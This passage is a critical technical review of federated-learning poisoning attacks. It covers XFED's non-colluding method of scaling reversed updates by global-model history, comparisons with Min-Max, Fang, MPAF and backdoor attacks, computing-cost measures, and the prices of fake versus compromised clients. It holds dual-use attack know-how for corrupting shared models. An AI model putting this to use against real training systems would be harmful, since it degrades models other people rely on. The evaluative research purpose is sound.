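The definition still has two gaps. Anything a client learned before round $t$ counts as prior knowledge, so clients could exchange their honest updates after each round and use them in the next. This is cross-update collusion, as the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses the term. A command server could also collect all the clients' honest updates and send each client a slightly different instruction. No two clients would receive the same instruction, so the attack would satisfy the formula even though the definition's wording forbids it.

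XFED doesn't exploit either gap, because its threat model bars a client from communicating with anything outside its own device. That rule is a better test of non-collusion than the formula. Under it, no input to a client's update may come from another malicious client or a command server after training begins.

### Estimating a safe distance alone

An XFED client trains honestly to get $\phi^b$, then moves it a distance $\mu$ in one of two harmful directions. The version called $X_{uv}$ uses the direction opposite to $\phi^b$, while $X_{sgn}$ uses the opposite of each entry's sign, so all parameters move equally far.

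Min-Max also adds a harmful direction to an honest starting point, but it takes the permitted distance from the spread between pooled updates. An XFED client looks at how much the global model changed in recent rounds. For each parameter it computes the median change and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median), and then sets

$$\mu = \lVert \text{med} + \lambda \cdot \text{mad} \rVert.$$

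The main experiments use $\lambda = 4$, and the authors recommend a history of eight rounds.

The change in the global model is an indirect substitute for the spread among clients. It shows how far clients move together, but averaging cancels most of the differences between them that the spread measures. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities aren't equal, but argue that the global change still indicates how large a movement the server accepts.

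The broadcast may also give the clients a common direction. In the paper's notation, $\phi^b$ is the client's whole local model rather than its change from the global model. If the code follows that notation, $X_{uv}$ pushes toward a model whose parameters are all zero. All clients start the round from the same global model, so their directions are nearly the same if one round of training changes the model only slightly. Their updates would then reinforce each other almost as well as if the clients had agreed on a direction.

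### The experiment

Mouri and colleagues used six datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), Purchase-100 (shopping records) and HAR (motion data from 30 smartphone users). Most tests had 30 to 200 clients, 20% of them malicious, and every client trained in every round. The six earlier attacks had access to different information.

| Attack | Honest updates it uses | Has genuine data? | Knows the aggregation rule? |
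|---|---|---|---|
| XFED | The client's own | Yes | No |
| A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, Min-Sum | Those of all compromised clients | Yes | No |
| Fang | Those of all compromised clients | Yes | Yes |
| MPAF, PoisonedFL | None | No | No |

MPAF and PoisonedFL use fake clients. In MPAF (Cao and Gong, 2022), every fake client pulls the global model toward a "base model" that the attacker chose beforehand for its low accuracy. PoisonedFL (Xie and colleagues) keeps the malicious updates consistent from round to round so that their effects don't cancel out.

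The next table gives some of the attack impacts, in percentage points. The XFED figures are for $X_{uv}$, usually the stronger version. The authors ran Fang only against plain averaging, median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, because it has no version for the other defenses.

| Data and aggregation rule | XFED | Min-Max | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FLAME | 79.24 | 34.07 | not run |
| MNIST, FoolsGold | 36.11 | 3.56 | not run |
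| MNIST, FLTrust | 7.35 | 8.25 | not run |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 15.19 | 13.64 | 21.27 |
| MNIST, plain averaging | 81.43 | 17.70 | 85.22 |
| EMNIST, cross-device, Multi-Krum | 15.56 | 22.39 | 22.64 |

In the last row, Min-Sum, MPAF and PoisonedFL also did more damage than XFED. Yet Mouri and colleagues write that $X_{uv}$ beats all the earlier attacks "for all the combinations of aggregation rules, dataset, and model architecture". They add that Fang sometimes wins by a small margin under Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, and that FLTrust resists XFED. Their main table contains 80 combinations, with ten aggregation rules tested on each of eight pairings of a dataset with a network or setting. The number of combinations in which $X_{uv}$ beats all six earlier attacks does not match their claim.

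| Aggregation rule | XFED leads | Ties for first | Trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Median | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Multi-Krum | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| FLTrust | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| FoolsGold | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| FLAME | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed together | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 2 | 32 |

The three defenses in the last group look for outliers in different ways. Clipped-Clustering shortens long updates, sorts all updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive, negative and zero entries, and FreqFed looks for unusual frequency patterns.

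XFED is strong against defenses that try to filter out suspicious clients, but it usually loses to some earlier attack under the older aggregation rules. The extra information given to Fang explains only a few of those losses. XFED leads in 7 of the 32 combinations that include Fang, and would lead in only 11 if we left Fang out.

Small gaps in either direction are weak evidence of which attack is stronger. In a separate MNIST test of $X_{uv}$ with nine history lengths, the impact under FLTrust varied between 1.79 and 7.46 points with no trend, so XFED's deficit of 0.90 points against Min-Max could easily be chance. XFED is less than one point from its strongest rival in 20 of the 80 combinations, including the two ties. The FoolsGold result is much more reliable, because XFED's impact stayed between 28.75 and 36.59 points in all nine runs, far above Min-Max's 3.56.

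Some of the baseline figures on Fashion-MNIST are doubtful. The paper reports results for two networks trained on this dataset, and their accuracy without an attack differs. Yet 13 of the attack impacts for Min-Max, A Little Is Enough and Fang are identical to two decimals for both networks. XFED's figures differ, for example 43.04 and 55.27 points under plain averaging. The baseline results for one network were probably also entered in the other's rows by mistake.

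XFED also tests cross-device learning, with 50,000 clients for EMNIST and 10,000 for Purchase-100. The server picks 1% of them in each round. Mouri and colleagues attribute some unusual Purchase-100 results to rounds with few or no attackers. But with 100 clients per Purchase-100 round and 20% of clients malicious, a round has 20 attackers on average, and the chance of having none is about one in five billion. These tests are more similar to the full-participation tests than the number of clients suggests.

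### What a handicap can prove

The comparison deliberately gives XFED less information than Min-Max, so if XFED does more damage, better information can't be the reason. An unequal comparison like this can support a conclusion as long as every inequality works against the attack the researchers favor. XFED beats Min-Max, Min-Sum and A Little Is Enough under FLAME, which shows that attackers don't need to communicate to do serious damage. Blocking communication between compromised devices therefore wouldn't be enough to make the system safe.

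A loss is harder to interpret than a win when an attack has less information than the one it is compared with. XFED trailed Min-Max on cross-device EMNIST with Multi-Krum, which may have been because it lacked the pooled updates or because its method is worse against Multi-Krum.

Compared with MPAF and PoisonedFL, however, XFED has more information. Its clients have genuine data and an honest update to start from, while the other attacks' fake clients have neither. XFED's wins over these two attacks may simply reflect that advantage. Under plain averaging on HAR, MPAF beats XFED by 90.20 points to 60.12 despite having less information.

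The argument also requires that the competing attacks, which had the advantage, were run properly. Cao and Gong report that MPAF reduced accuracy on their Purchase dataset by 32% with trimmed mean and 10% fake clients. In the XFED experiments, MPAF reduced accuracy on Purchase-100 by only 24.24 points with trimmed mean and 20% fake clients. This difference is a reason to check how Mouri and colleagues tuned MPAF, but it doesn't prove they tuned it badly, because the set-ups differ in other ways.

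XFED's implementation of FLAME also needs checking, because the paper describes FLAME as removing updates that lie too far from the global model, whereas the original FLAME filters updates by direction. If the code follows the paper's description, the FLAME results are for a different defense.

Colluding clients can ignore each other's messages and run a non-colluding attack such as XFED, so their best attack is at least as strong as the best one available to clients working alone. Even a perfectly run test that gives XFED less information than its rivals therefore can't show that collusion is useless. XFED's wins show that some well-known colluding attacks use their extra information poorly.

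### The missing two-by-two experiment

To measure the effect of collusion, researchers have to run the same attack with and without it. Mouri and colleagues ran each attack either with collusion or without it, but not both. These are their results for MNIST with FLAME.

| Attack impact | Clients work alone | Clients pool their updates |
|---|---|---|
| XFED | 79.24 | not run |
| Min-Max | not run | 34.07 |

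If $I$ is the attack impact, the gap between the two known cells is

$$I_{\text{XFED, alone}} - I_{\text{Min-Max, pooled}} = \underbrace{(I_{\text{XFED, alone}} - I_{\text{Min-Max, alone}})}_{\text{difference in method}} - \underbrace{(I_{\text{Min-Max, pooled}} - I_{\text{Min-Max, alone}})}_{\text{benefit of pooling}}.$$

The gap is 45.17 points. The experiment is consistent with XFED's method being better by 55.17 points, if pooling adds 10 points to Min-Max's result, or by 35.17 points, if pooling subtracts 10.

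Other results in the paper suggest that the method matters a great deal. Under FLAME on MNIST, $X_{uv}$ had an impact of 79.24 points and $X_{sgn}$ only 3.38, although the two have the same information and differ only in direction. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which makes $X_{uv}$ push less far, reduced its impact under FLAME to 34.21 points, almost exactly the same as Min-Max's. Changing the direction or distance can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between XFED and Min-Max without changing who communicates with whom.

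The bottom left cell needs care because a Min-Max client acting alone has no spread to measure. If it used XFED's estimate from past global models instead, both attacks would add a harmful direction to the client's own honest update and take the distance from the model's history. They could then differ only in the direction, and the paper doesn't state which direction its Min-Max used.

A cleaner experiment would therefore make direction one of the two factors and communication the other.

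| | Clients use their own update and past global models | Clients use their pooled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed honest update | $X_{uv}$ | to be run |
| Reversed signs | $X_{sgn}$ | to be run |

The researchers would use the same compromised clients, data and random seeds in all four cells, and repeat all four several times. The difference between columns would then measure the value of pooling, and comparing the two rows would show whether that value depends on the direction. Faker's cooperation test, despite its problems, is one row of this table.

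For FoolsGold, the experiment would need a third group of clients that pool their honest updates but send different poisoned ones. Clients in the usual colluding attacks both pool information and send the same update, which FoolsGold penalizes, and the third group would separate these two effects. On MNIST, the attacks that send identical or nearly identical updates had impacts of 2.49 to 4.48 points under FoolsGold, while both versions of XFED reached about 36. MPAF is among the low-impact attacks even though its clients don't need to communicate, which suggests that the similarity of the updates matters more than how the clients arrived at them. But on CIFAR-10, MPAF had an impact of 52.18 points under FoolsGold, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

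### Earlier attacks without collusion

Mouri and colleagues claim in their introduction to be the first to investigate non-collusive model poisoning. They later narrow this claim to attacks on Byzantine-robust aggregation, and in the abstract they call XFED the first non-collusive attack that doesn't depend on the aggregation rule. Earlier work contradicts the first two claims. Whether it also contradicts the third depends on how we treat fake clients.

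Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied one malicious client, which they described as "non-colluding". The attack meets the XFED definition automatically because there is no pair of attackers to compare. It aimed to make the model misclassify a chosen image, for example a sandal as a sneaker, while staying accurate on everything else. With ten clients, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack also worked against the median, but the attacker used different settings for the two rules, so the attack wasn't independent of the aggregation rule.

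Bhagoji and colleagues also used past global models to estimate what the other clients would send. In the second round of one test, this raised the model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82. Cao and Gong tried a "history attack" that reverses the last change to the global model, but it had little effect against defenses such as trimmed mean. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) likewise estimates an honest model from earlier global models. XFED's newer step is to use this history to decide how far a client can safely deviate.

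Faker is a closer precedent because it involves many independent attackers. Wang and colleagues tested up to 50 at once against defenses including Krum. Faker's clients know the defense, so only the claim in XFED's abstract excludes them.

MPAF is also evidence against that claim. In round $t$, each fake client sends $\lambda(w' - w^t)$, where $w'$ is the base model and $w^t$ is the current global model. The attacker chooses $w'$ in advance and the server broadcasts $w^t$, so no client needs anything from another. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule either. MPAF, published four years before XFED, therefore satisfies the repaired definition. If $X_{uv}$ does push toward an all-zero model, it resembles MPAF with an all-zero base model, except that it starts from honest training and limits the distance.

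Mouri and colleagues could reply that one attacker runs all the fake clients, whereas their definition covers compromised ones. This difference is real, but it concerns where the clients come from, not what information they share. They can still claim that XFED is new as an untargeted attack by many compromised clients that neither communicate nor know the aggregation rule, and that adjust the size of their push to avoid detection.

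Two papers from 2024 study attackers who don't share a goal. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave each of up to eight attackers a different trigger and target class, with plain averaging on the server. In one test, the attackers each took part in one round, ten rounds apart, and multiplied their updates by 100. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but most had nearly vanished by the next attack. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.89%. A lone attacker's backdoor on the same dataset had recovered to nearly 70% after 100 rounds. The two tests ran for different lengths of time, but the contrast suggests that the attackers erased each other's backdoors.

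Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Infighting in the Dark*. The model tends to process images with different triggers similarly to each other, and differently from images of any normal class. When attackers train it to assign these images to different classes, their backdoors rely on many of the same neurons, so only the dominant attacker succeeds. In Li and colleagues' attack, each attacker adjusts its trigger until the model processes images containing it like ordinary members of the target class. The attackers then interfere with each other much less, and their backdoors succeed more than 97% of the time on average, still without communication.

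These attackers fit the XFED formula, which sets no condition on goals, but they don't fit the paper's description of clients that "share a common adversarial objective". The shared objective helps XFED considerably, because the malware gives every client the same aim and their effects add up even though they never communicate.

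## Running time in FLPoison and other studies: four units that cannot be compared directly

Mouri and colleagues compare the damage done by XFED and colluding attacks, but not their running times. Finding out which attack takes the least computing time means combining several studies, which all use different units. Zhang and colleagues report the running times of attacks in their benchmark, FLPoison, as multiples of ordinary training time. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how long whole training runs take to converge. Mouri and colleagues time whole runs with a fixed number of rounds, but only for XFED. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) measures the seconds one malicious client needs in one round.

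In the table, FedSA is the attack by Pan and colleagues, and FMPA is the one from *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*.

| Study | What the time covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The attack in an average round, relative to normal training | Fang: 97 times |
| Pan and colleagues | The whole simulation until convergence | A Little Is Enough: 37 min 43 s; Min-Max: 38 min 17 s; Min-Sum: 38 min 18 s; FMPA: 56 min 26 s; FedSA: 1 h 6 s |
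| Mouri and colleagues | The whole simulation, 275 rounds | XFED: 1,680 to 1,833 s |
| Xu and colleagues | One client's attack in one round | ACE: 0.004 s, against 1.10 s of local training |

### FLPoison: multiples of ordinary training

FLPoison runs all its attacks and defenses in one code base, which removes many of the differences between separate implementations. For the timing test, Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST for 300 rounds and averaged the time each attack added per round. All clients had a similar mix of digits.

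Fang's attack took the longest, at 97 times as long as normal training. AlterMin, Min-Sum and Min-Max were also among the slowest. In AlterMin, an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, a single client alternates between training toward its harmful goal and training to look inconspicuous, so it trains for several passes where other clients train for one. Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that alters only parameters honest clients rarely change, takes extra time to find those parameters. A Little Is Enough took less time, as did two very simple attacks, sending random noise and sending the client's own update with the sign reversed.

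The figure of 97 is high in large part because the honest clients do so little training. In this test, a client computes one gradient from one batch of 64 images and sends it. If 50 clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each has 1,200, or about 19 batches. A client that went through all its images once per round would train for about 19 times as long, and the same attack would take about five times as long as normal training instead of 97 times.

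The benchmark's code also affects the times. Zhang and colleagues attribute the running time of A Little Is Enough to computing $z$, the size of the shift, from the inverse of the normal distribution. But $z$ depends only on the two client counts, so an attacker can compute it once before training and reuse it.

### Why searching is slow

Zhang and colleagues attribute the running time of Fang's attack to its repeated runs of Krum, which are more complex than the distance checks in a Min-Max or Min-Sum search.

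The running time of a search is roughly the number of trials times the time per trial. Krum compares every pair of models, so doubling the number of pooled models makes each trial take about four times as long. Suppose ten malicious clients pool their honest models and add one crafted model. Krum then computes 55 distances per trial, or 935 in a search of 17 trials. Of the 55, 45 are distances between honest models, which don't change from one trial to the next. Code that stored them would compute only 215 distances in total, less than a quarter as many. A benchmark that calls the server's Krum function in every trial recomputes them, so it measures a longer running time than the attack needs.

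A search against a more elaborate defense would take even longer. Zhang and colleagues also timed the defenses relative to plain averaging. Krum and four other statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long, and DnC, which looks for outliers with a matrix decomposition, took 735 times as long. If the attacker's copy of a defense takes as long to run as the server's, each trial against DnC therefore takes at least about 14 times as long as one against Krum.

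The attack and defense figures in FLPoison aren't comparable, because training a model takes much longer than averaging a few updates. The highest defense figure is 1,710,000 times the averaging time, for DeepSight, which feeds up to 20,000 random inputs through the submitted models. If averaging takes a tenth of a millisecond, DeepSight needs almost three minutes per round, or 14 hours for 300 rounds. That is possible, but the figure could also contain a misplaced digit.

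### More computation doesn't reliably buy more damage

FLPoison also reports how much damage the slow attacks do. The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the defenses, similar and dissimilar client data, and two training algorithms. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Computing cost | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 95.1 | 71.2 |
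| Fang | highest | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Min-Max | high | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-Sum | high | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| A Little Is Enough | low | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Reversed sign | low | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Random noise | low | 66.5 | 50.3 |

Random noise did as much damage as Fang's attack on CIFAR10, and reversing the sign did slightly more damage than Fang's attack on MNIST. Both of these simpler attacks take little compute and need nothing from other clients, so an attacker could run them without collusion.

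But these averages favor crude attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that noise and reversed signs work well against defenses that detect outliers without a robust statistic or a trusted reference. An attacker facing a stronger defense may still need the search. Still, the averages show that a long running time isn't evidence of a strong attack.

The short rounds of local training that make Fang's attack look slow also make it look more damaging. On MNIST, accuracy under the attack averaged 56.8% when clients computed one gradient per round and 65.2% when they trained for longer.

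### Whole runs hide the attack

Pan and colleagues timed five attacks against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, using the image classifier AlexNet and 50 clients, five of which were malicious by default. The running times include honest clients' training and the server's work as well as the attack.

The running times of A Little Is Enough and Min-Max differ by only 34 seconds, or 1.5%, although FLPoison puts them in different cost classes. The main reason is probably that honest training takes up most of the running time. In the CIFAR10 experiments by Pan and colleagues, each client trains on 1,000 images five times per round in batches of ten, which makes 500 training steps per client and 25,000 for all 50 clients. A search can take much longer than one of these steps and still add little to the total.

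How much an attack lengthens the run also depends on how the simulation schedules the clients. Suppose the attack takes exactly as long as one client's local training and the server's time is negligible.

| How the simulation works | Increase in the length of the run |
|---|---|
| Clients run one after another, and one attacker computes for all five | 2% |
| Clients run one after another, and each attacker computes its own update | 10% |
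| All clients run in parallel, each on its own processor | 100% |

Time to convergence also combines the time per round with the number of rounds, so two attacks get the same score if one takes twice as long per round but converges in half as many rounds. Pan and colleagues say that FedSA can reduce the number of rounds by adjusting how fast it poisons the model. Convergence means something different for FedSA, which tries to bring the model to a chosen accuracy, such as 60%, instead of doing as much damage as possible.

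The attacker also has to prepare a reference model before the run. FedSA steers the global model toward this deliberately mediocre model, which the attacker can obtain by stopping training early. In these experiments, FMPA needed a new reference model for every target accuracy, while FedSA could reuse one. Pan and colleagues don't say whether their times include this preparation.

Mouri and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at 275, so how quickly the model converges doesn't affect their times. They used MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and varied how many past changes in the global model each XFED client keeps. The run took 1,680.02 seconds with four changes and 1,833.48 seconds with 180.

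They call these figures the execution time of the attack, but most of that time must be spent on something else, presumably ordinary training, aggregation and testing. Keeping 45 times as much history lengthened the run by only 9%, and the increase would have been much larger if the attack accounted for most of the time. A run without the attack would have shown how long the other work takes.

### ACE replaces training instead of adding to it

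Unlike the other attacks, ACE makes a client with poor data look like a valuable contributor in federated systems that pay clients according to how much they contribute. Xu and colleagues designed it to leave the global model's accuracy intact, so its speed doesn't indicate how quickly an attacker can damage a model.

An ACE client predicts the next global update from earlier ones and sends the prediction. With a small convolutional network on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card, this took 0.004 seconds per round, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. Most attacks on accuracy compute an honest update first and then do extra work. ACE skips the honest training, so its client uses less than 1% of an honest client's computing time.

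The 0.004 seconds apply only to rounds in which the client uses the prediction. In the first few rounds it has no history to predict from, and later it discards predictions that look unreliable. In those rounds it either trains normally or resends the previous global update. Predicting in all 60 rounds of the experiments would take 0.24 seconds, but training normally in just three would take 3.3 seconds. The average time per round therefore depends mainly on how often the client trains normally.

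### A common measure

Dividing the attack's time by the time the same device needs for honest training would put these results on one scale:

$$r = \frac{T_{\text{attack}}}{T_{\text{train}}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{attack}}$ is the per-device attack time and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time for one round of honest local training. An attacker that trains honestly and then attacks does $1 + r$ times the work of an honest client. An ACE attacker doesn't train, so its total work is $r = 0.0036$ times that of an honest client.

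A whole-run time can be converted if the study also reports a run without an attack. Suppose the simulation handles the clients one after another for $R$ rounds, and $k$ clients compute the attack in each round. Then

$$r = \frac{T_{\text{run with attack}} - T_{\text{run without}}}{R \, k \, T_{\text{train}}}.$$

Pan and colleagues list no run without an attack, but A Little Is Enough takes so little computation that its run can stand in for one. If all their runs lasted the full 100 rounds, that run's 2,263 seconds come to at most 0.45 seconds of training per client per round. This gives the following rough values of $r$.

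| Attack | Extra time in the whole run | One client computes for all | Each of five computes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | 34 s | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| FMPA | 1,123 s | 25 | 5.0 |
| FedSA | 1,343 s | 30 | 5.9 |

These estimates are probably low, because the 0.45 seconds include some of the server's work and the stand-in run includes some attack time. The Min-Max row is also uncertain because other programs on the same computer could have caused a difference of 34 seconds in a 38-minute run.

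Even so, the conversion makes FedSA's overhead look much larger. Its whole run is 59% slower than A Little Is Enough's, but the attack adds 6 to 30 times the work of one client's normal training.

For XFED, the published times show only how much time the longer history adds. Keeping 180 changes instead of four lengthened the run by 153 seconds, or 9%. Spread over 275 rounds and 20 attackers, that is 0.028 seconds per attacker per round. Honest training took at most 0.061 seconds per client, again assuming that clients ran one after another. The longer history therefore adds at least 0.46 to $r$, the equivalent of nearly half a client's normal training time.

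### What has to accompany the ratio

The ratio for a given attack varies with the experimental setup. Training time grows with the number of images and the number of passes over them, while search time grows with the number of pooled updates and the number of trials. Both also grow with model size, but this effect only partly cancels out in the ratio, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image during training but only about once in each distance calculation. The same search therefore tends to have a lower ratio on a convolutional network than on a fully connected one with as many parameters.

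The amount of local training can change the ratio of attack time to a client's training time by orders of magnitude. If the 34 seconds for Min-Max are real and one client computes the attack for all, the attack takes 0.34 seconds per round, or 0.75 times a client's training time. If the client took one training step per round instead of 500, the ratio would be about 375.

*BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark for backdoor attacks, criticizes earlier studies for using inconsistent numbers of clients, attack frequencies and data splits. All three also affect the cost of an attack:

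- With more clients in the simulation, a given attack makes up a smaller share of the whole run. If the malicious fraction stays the same, more clients also means more pooled updates and a slower search.
- An attacker who takes part in every tenth round has a tenth of the average extra load, but the load in the rounds it attacks is unchanged.
- An uneven data split gives clients different training times. In one of the splits Xu and colleagues use for MNIST, the smallest of ten clients has 110 images and the largest has 1,086. If both run an attack that takes the same time, the ratio is about ten times as high for the smallest.

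A study should therefore report both times in seconds and their ratio, along with the hardware, model size, number of clients and local training settings. For an attack that searches, it should also report the search's stopping threshold and the typical number of trials.

The comparison also depends on how many attackers do the computation. If $k$ of $m$ malicious clients compute the update and the others copy it, the average extra work per malicious client is $rk/m$. So Faker could be faster than its rivals on one device and still use more computation across the group. It is unclear from the description of FLPoison's test whether the 97 is for one malicious client or for all of them together.

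### Memory, communication and phones

A fast attack can still need more memory than a small device has available. Mouri and colleagues warn that storing a long history may be impractical for malware hiding on a phone. Each stored change to their MNIST network takes about 2.1 megabytes, so a history of four changes needs 8.5 megabytes, the recommended eight need 17 megabytes, and 180 need 383 megabytes. A longer history showed no clear benefit in the XFED tests.

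In a colluding attack with 20 attackers, the client that builds the poisoned update has to hold 20 honest updates in extra memory, or 43 megabytes for this network, and the other attackers need almost none. Xu and colleagues report 42.43 megabytes of extra storage for each ACE client that uses the last three rounds.

These amounts grow with the model. ResNet-18, the larger network in FLPoison, has about 11 million parameters, or 45 megabytes per copy. Eight past changes would take about 360 megabytes on every XFED client. A coordinator with 19 accomplices would have to receive about 850 megabytes of updates in each round and send as much back. This would take more than two minutes on a connection of 100 megabits per second in each direction. Running times from a simulation on one machine include neither the storage nor the network transfers.

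None of the four studies reports timing an attack on a phone. Xu and colleagues cite phones as a reason to keep attacks efficient, but they measured ACE on the workstation graphics card. Mouri and colleagues host their code on Google Colab, a cloud service that may assign different processors to different sessions, so running times from Colab are comparable only if they were measured on the same type of machine.

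Dividing attack time by training time only partly corrects for hardware. Graphics cards greatly speed up training, but they may do less for a search made up of many small steps. Suppose a phone trains 100 times as slowly as the workstation but runs the attack only ten times as slowly. The ratio of attack time to training time on the phone is then a tenth of the ratio on the workstation, so an attack that looks slow relative to training on the workstation may look much less so on the phone.

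A high ratio may not stop an attacker either. If a phone trains on one batch in a tenth of a second, an attack that takes 97 times as long still finishes in under ten seconds, which would matter only if the server closed its rounds very quickly. If honest training takes five minutes, an attack with the same ratio takes about eight hours, and the update will almost certainly arrive too late.

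## Fake, compromised and mixed clients: matching attacks by price instead of by number

An attacker must first acquire clients, which may cost far more than computing the attack. Most comparisons ignore this cost and give every attack the same fraction of malicious clients. Mozaffari and colleagues instead put a price on each client and compare attackers who use compromised clients, fake clients or a mix of the two.

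### How the prices work

In their example, the attacker buys control of hijacked cameras and routers from the operator of a botnet, a network of infected devices. Each device costs \$1, but they give no source for this price. They assume that 1% of the devices run the application the attacker wants to poison, and that the seller doesn't know which ones.

Let $c$ be the price of a device, $p$ the share of devices that run the application, and $m$ the number of malicious clients the attacker wants.

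- **Compromised clients only.** The attacker has to buy $m/p$ devices on average to find $m$ with genuine data, which costs $cm/p$, or \$100 per client.
- **Fake clients only.** Any device will do, because the attacker can install the application itself. The cost is $cm$.
- **A mix with $m'$ compromised clients.** The attacker buys enough devices to find $m'$ with genuine data and uses the others as fake clients. The cost is $c\max(m'/p,\, m)$.

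The mix is cheap because it uses devices that the first attacker discards. That attacker buys 20,000 devices to get 200 compromised clients and discards the other 19,800.

These are average costs. If each device has a 1% chance of running the application, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 100 has none that run it. With 250 devices, that chance falls to 8%.

### Same fraction, same budget, same damage

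Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR10 among 1,000 clients and scored each attack by the best accuracy the model reached. The server picked 25 clients per round. With median aggregation and no attack, the best accuracy was 76.05%. The results below are for attacks with 20% of clients malicious.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Price | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 200 | \$20,000 | 10.61% |
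| Mixed | 1 compromised, 249 fake | \$250 | 13.29% |
| Fake | 251 | \$251 | 32.78% |

When the fraction of malicious clients is equal, compromised clients do the most damage, but only 2.7 points more than the mix, whose results had a standard deviation of 6.0 points over five runs.

At an equal budget of \$250, compromised clients are probably the least effective option. An attacker could buy only two or three of them, about 0.25% of all clients. Mozaffari and colleagues didn't test so few, but Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even 1% compromised clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings under robust rules such as trimmed mean. With \$20,000, an attacker could add 20,000 fake clients to the 1,000 genuine ones and control the median.

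We can also match the attacks by damage, using three other rows of the same results. A mix costing \$100 left the model with 49.08% accuracy, fake clients costing \$112 left it with 49.04%, and compromised clients costing \$5,000 left it with 48.01%. Compromised clients therefore cost about 50 times as much for nearly the same damage.

### What the single compromised client contributes

The mix did 19.5 points more damage than the fake clients, but the two attacks differ in their method as well as in one client's data. The fake clients ran MPAF, which doesn't use the aggregation rule, while the mixed and compromised clients ran an attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that is tuned to the rule.

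The mixed attacker also trained an image generator on the compromised client's pictures and gave the output to the fake clients. That client had one picture of an airplane and none of cats, frogs or trucks. In a separate test with 10% of clients malicious, five of them compromised, the generated images lowered accuracy under median to 33.48%. Copies of the real pictures lowered it only to 65.09%, less damage than MPAF did without any data (49.04%). Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the copies' weak result to updates that were too similar.

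To isolate the value of the genuine data, researchers would have to run the tuned attack on fake clients that hold something like unrelated public images. The prices also leave out the generator's computing time.

The aggregation rule matters too. This table gives the accuracy left on CIFAR10 with 20% of clients malicious.

| Rule | No attack | Fake | Mixed, 1 compromised | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
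| Median | 76.05% | 32.78% | 13.29% | 10.61% |
| Trimmed mean | 83.66% | 32.49% | 20.61% | 10.00% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.44% | 79.89% | 24.71% | 23.07% |
| Norm clipping, threshold 0.5 | 78.86% | 27.55% | 22.05% | 10.00% |

Fake clients are almost useless against Multi-Krum here, so an attacker with \$250 should choose the mix. Against norm clipping, the mix gains only 5.5 points.

Genuine data seem to help the attacker more on the FEMNIST handwriting dataset. With trimmed mean aggregation and 30% of clients malicious, an attack using only compromised clients reduced accuracy to 40.35% and cost \$102,000. The best mix of fake and compromised clients, with 17 compromised, reduced accuracy to 54.20% and cost \$1,700.

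### Changing the price assumptions

If every malicious client runs on a hijacked device, the price of a device doesn't affect the ranking of the three attacks, because it multiplies all their costs equally. The share of devices that run the application matters much more, and so does the price of a fake client if the attacker can create one without a hijacked device. The table gives the cost of each attack when 20% of clients are malicious.

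| Assumptions | 200 compromised | 1 compromised, 249 fake | 251 fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 per device, 1% run the application | \$20,000 | \$250 | \$251 |
| \$5 per device, 1% run it | \$100,000 | \$1,250 | \$1,255 |
| \$1 per device, 0.1% run it | \$200,000 | \$1,000 | \$251 |
| \$1 per device, 10% run it | \$2,000 | \$250 | \$251 |
| \$1 per device, all run it | \$200 | \$250 | \$251 |
| \$1 per device, 1% run it, extra fake clients cost 1 cent | \$20,000 | \$101.50 | \$2.51 |

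If more than 80% of devices run the application, compromised clients are the cheapest option and the most damaging. This could be the case for a keyboard preinstalled on most phones. For a rare application, even one compromised client is expensive.

The one-cent price in the last row is invented, but the case is realistic. Mozaffari and colleagues describe fake clients as software phones, many of which can run on one computer, yet they give each one the price of a hijacked device. If fake clients cost a cent each, the \$101.50 spent on the mix would buy 10,150 of them, enough to outnumber the genuine clients ten to one.

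The dollar amounts also depend on the size of the system. For an application with a million clients, an attacker needs 250,000 fake clients to reach a malicious fraction of 20%, which would cost \$250,000 at the original price. With compromised clients only, the attacker would have to buy 20 million devices for \$20 million.

### Fake clients change the denominator

Because fake clients also increase the total number of clients, an attacker needs more of them to reach a given malicious fraction. If a system starts with $N$ clients, and the attacker compromises $a$ of them and adds $b$ fake ones, the malicious fraction is

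$$q = \frac{a+b}{N+b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{qN-a}{1-q}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.2$, the attacker needs 250 fake clients (Mozaffari and colleagues used 251) or 200 compromised ones. Each additional fake client increases the attacker's share of clients by less than the one before, so 500 make up a third of all clients and 1,000 make up half.

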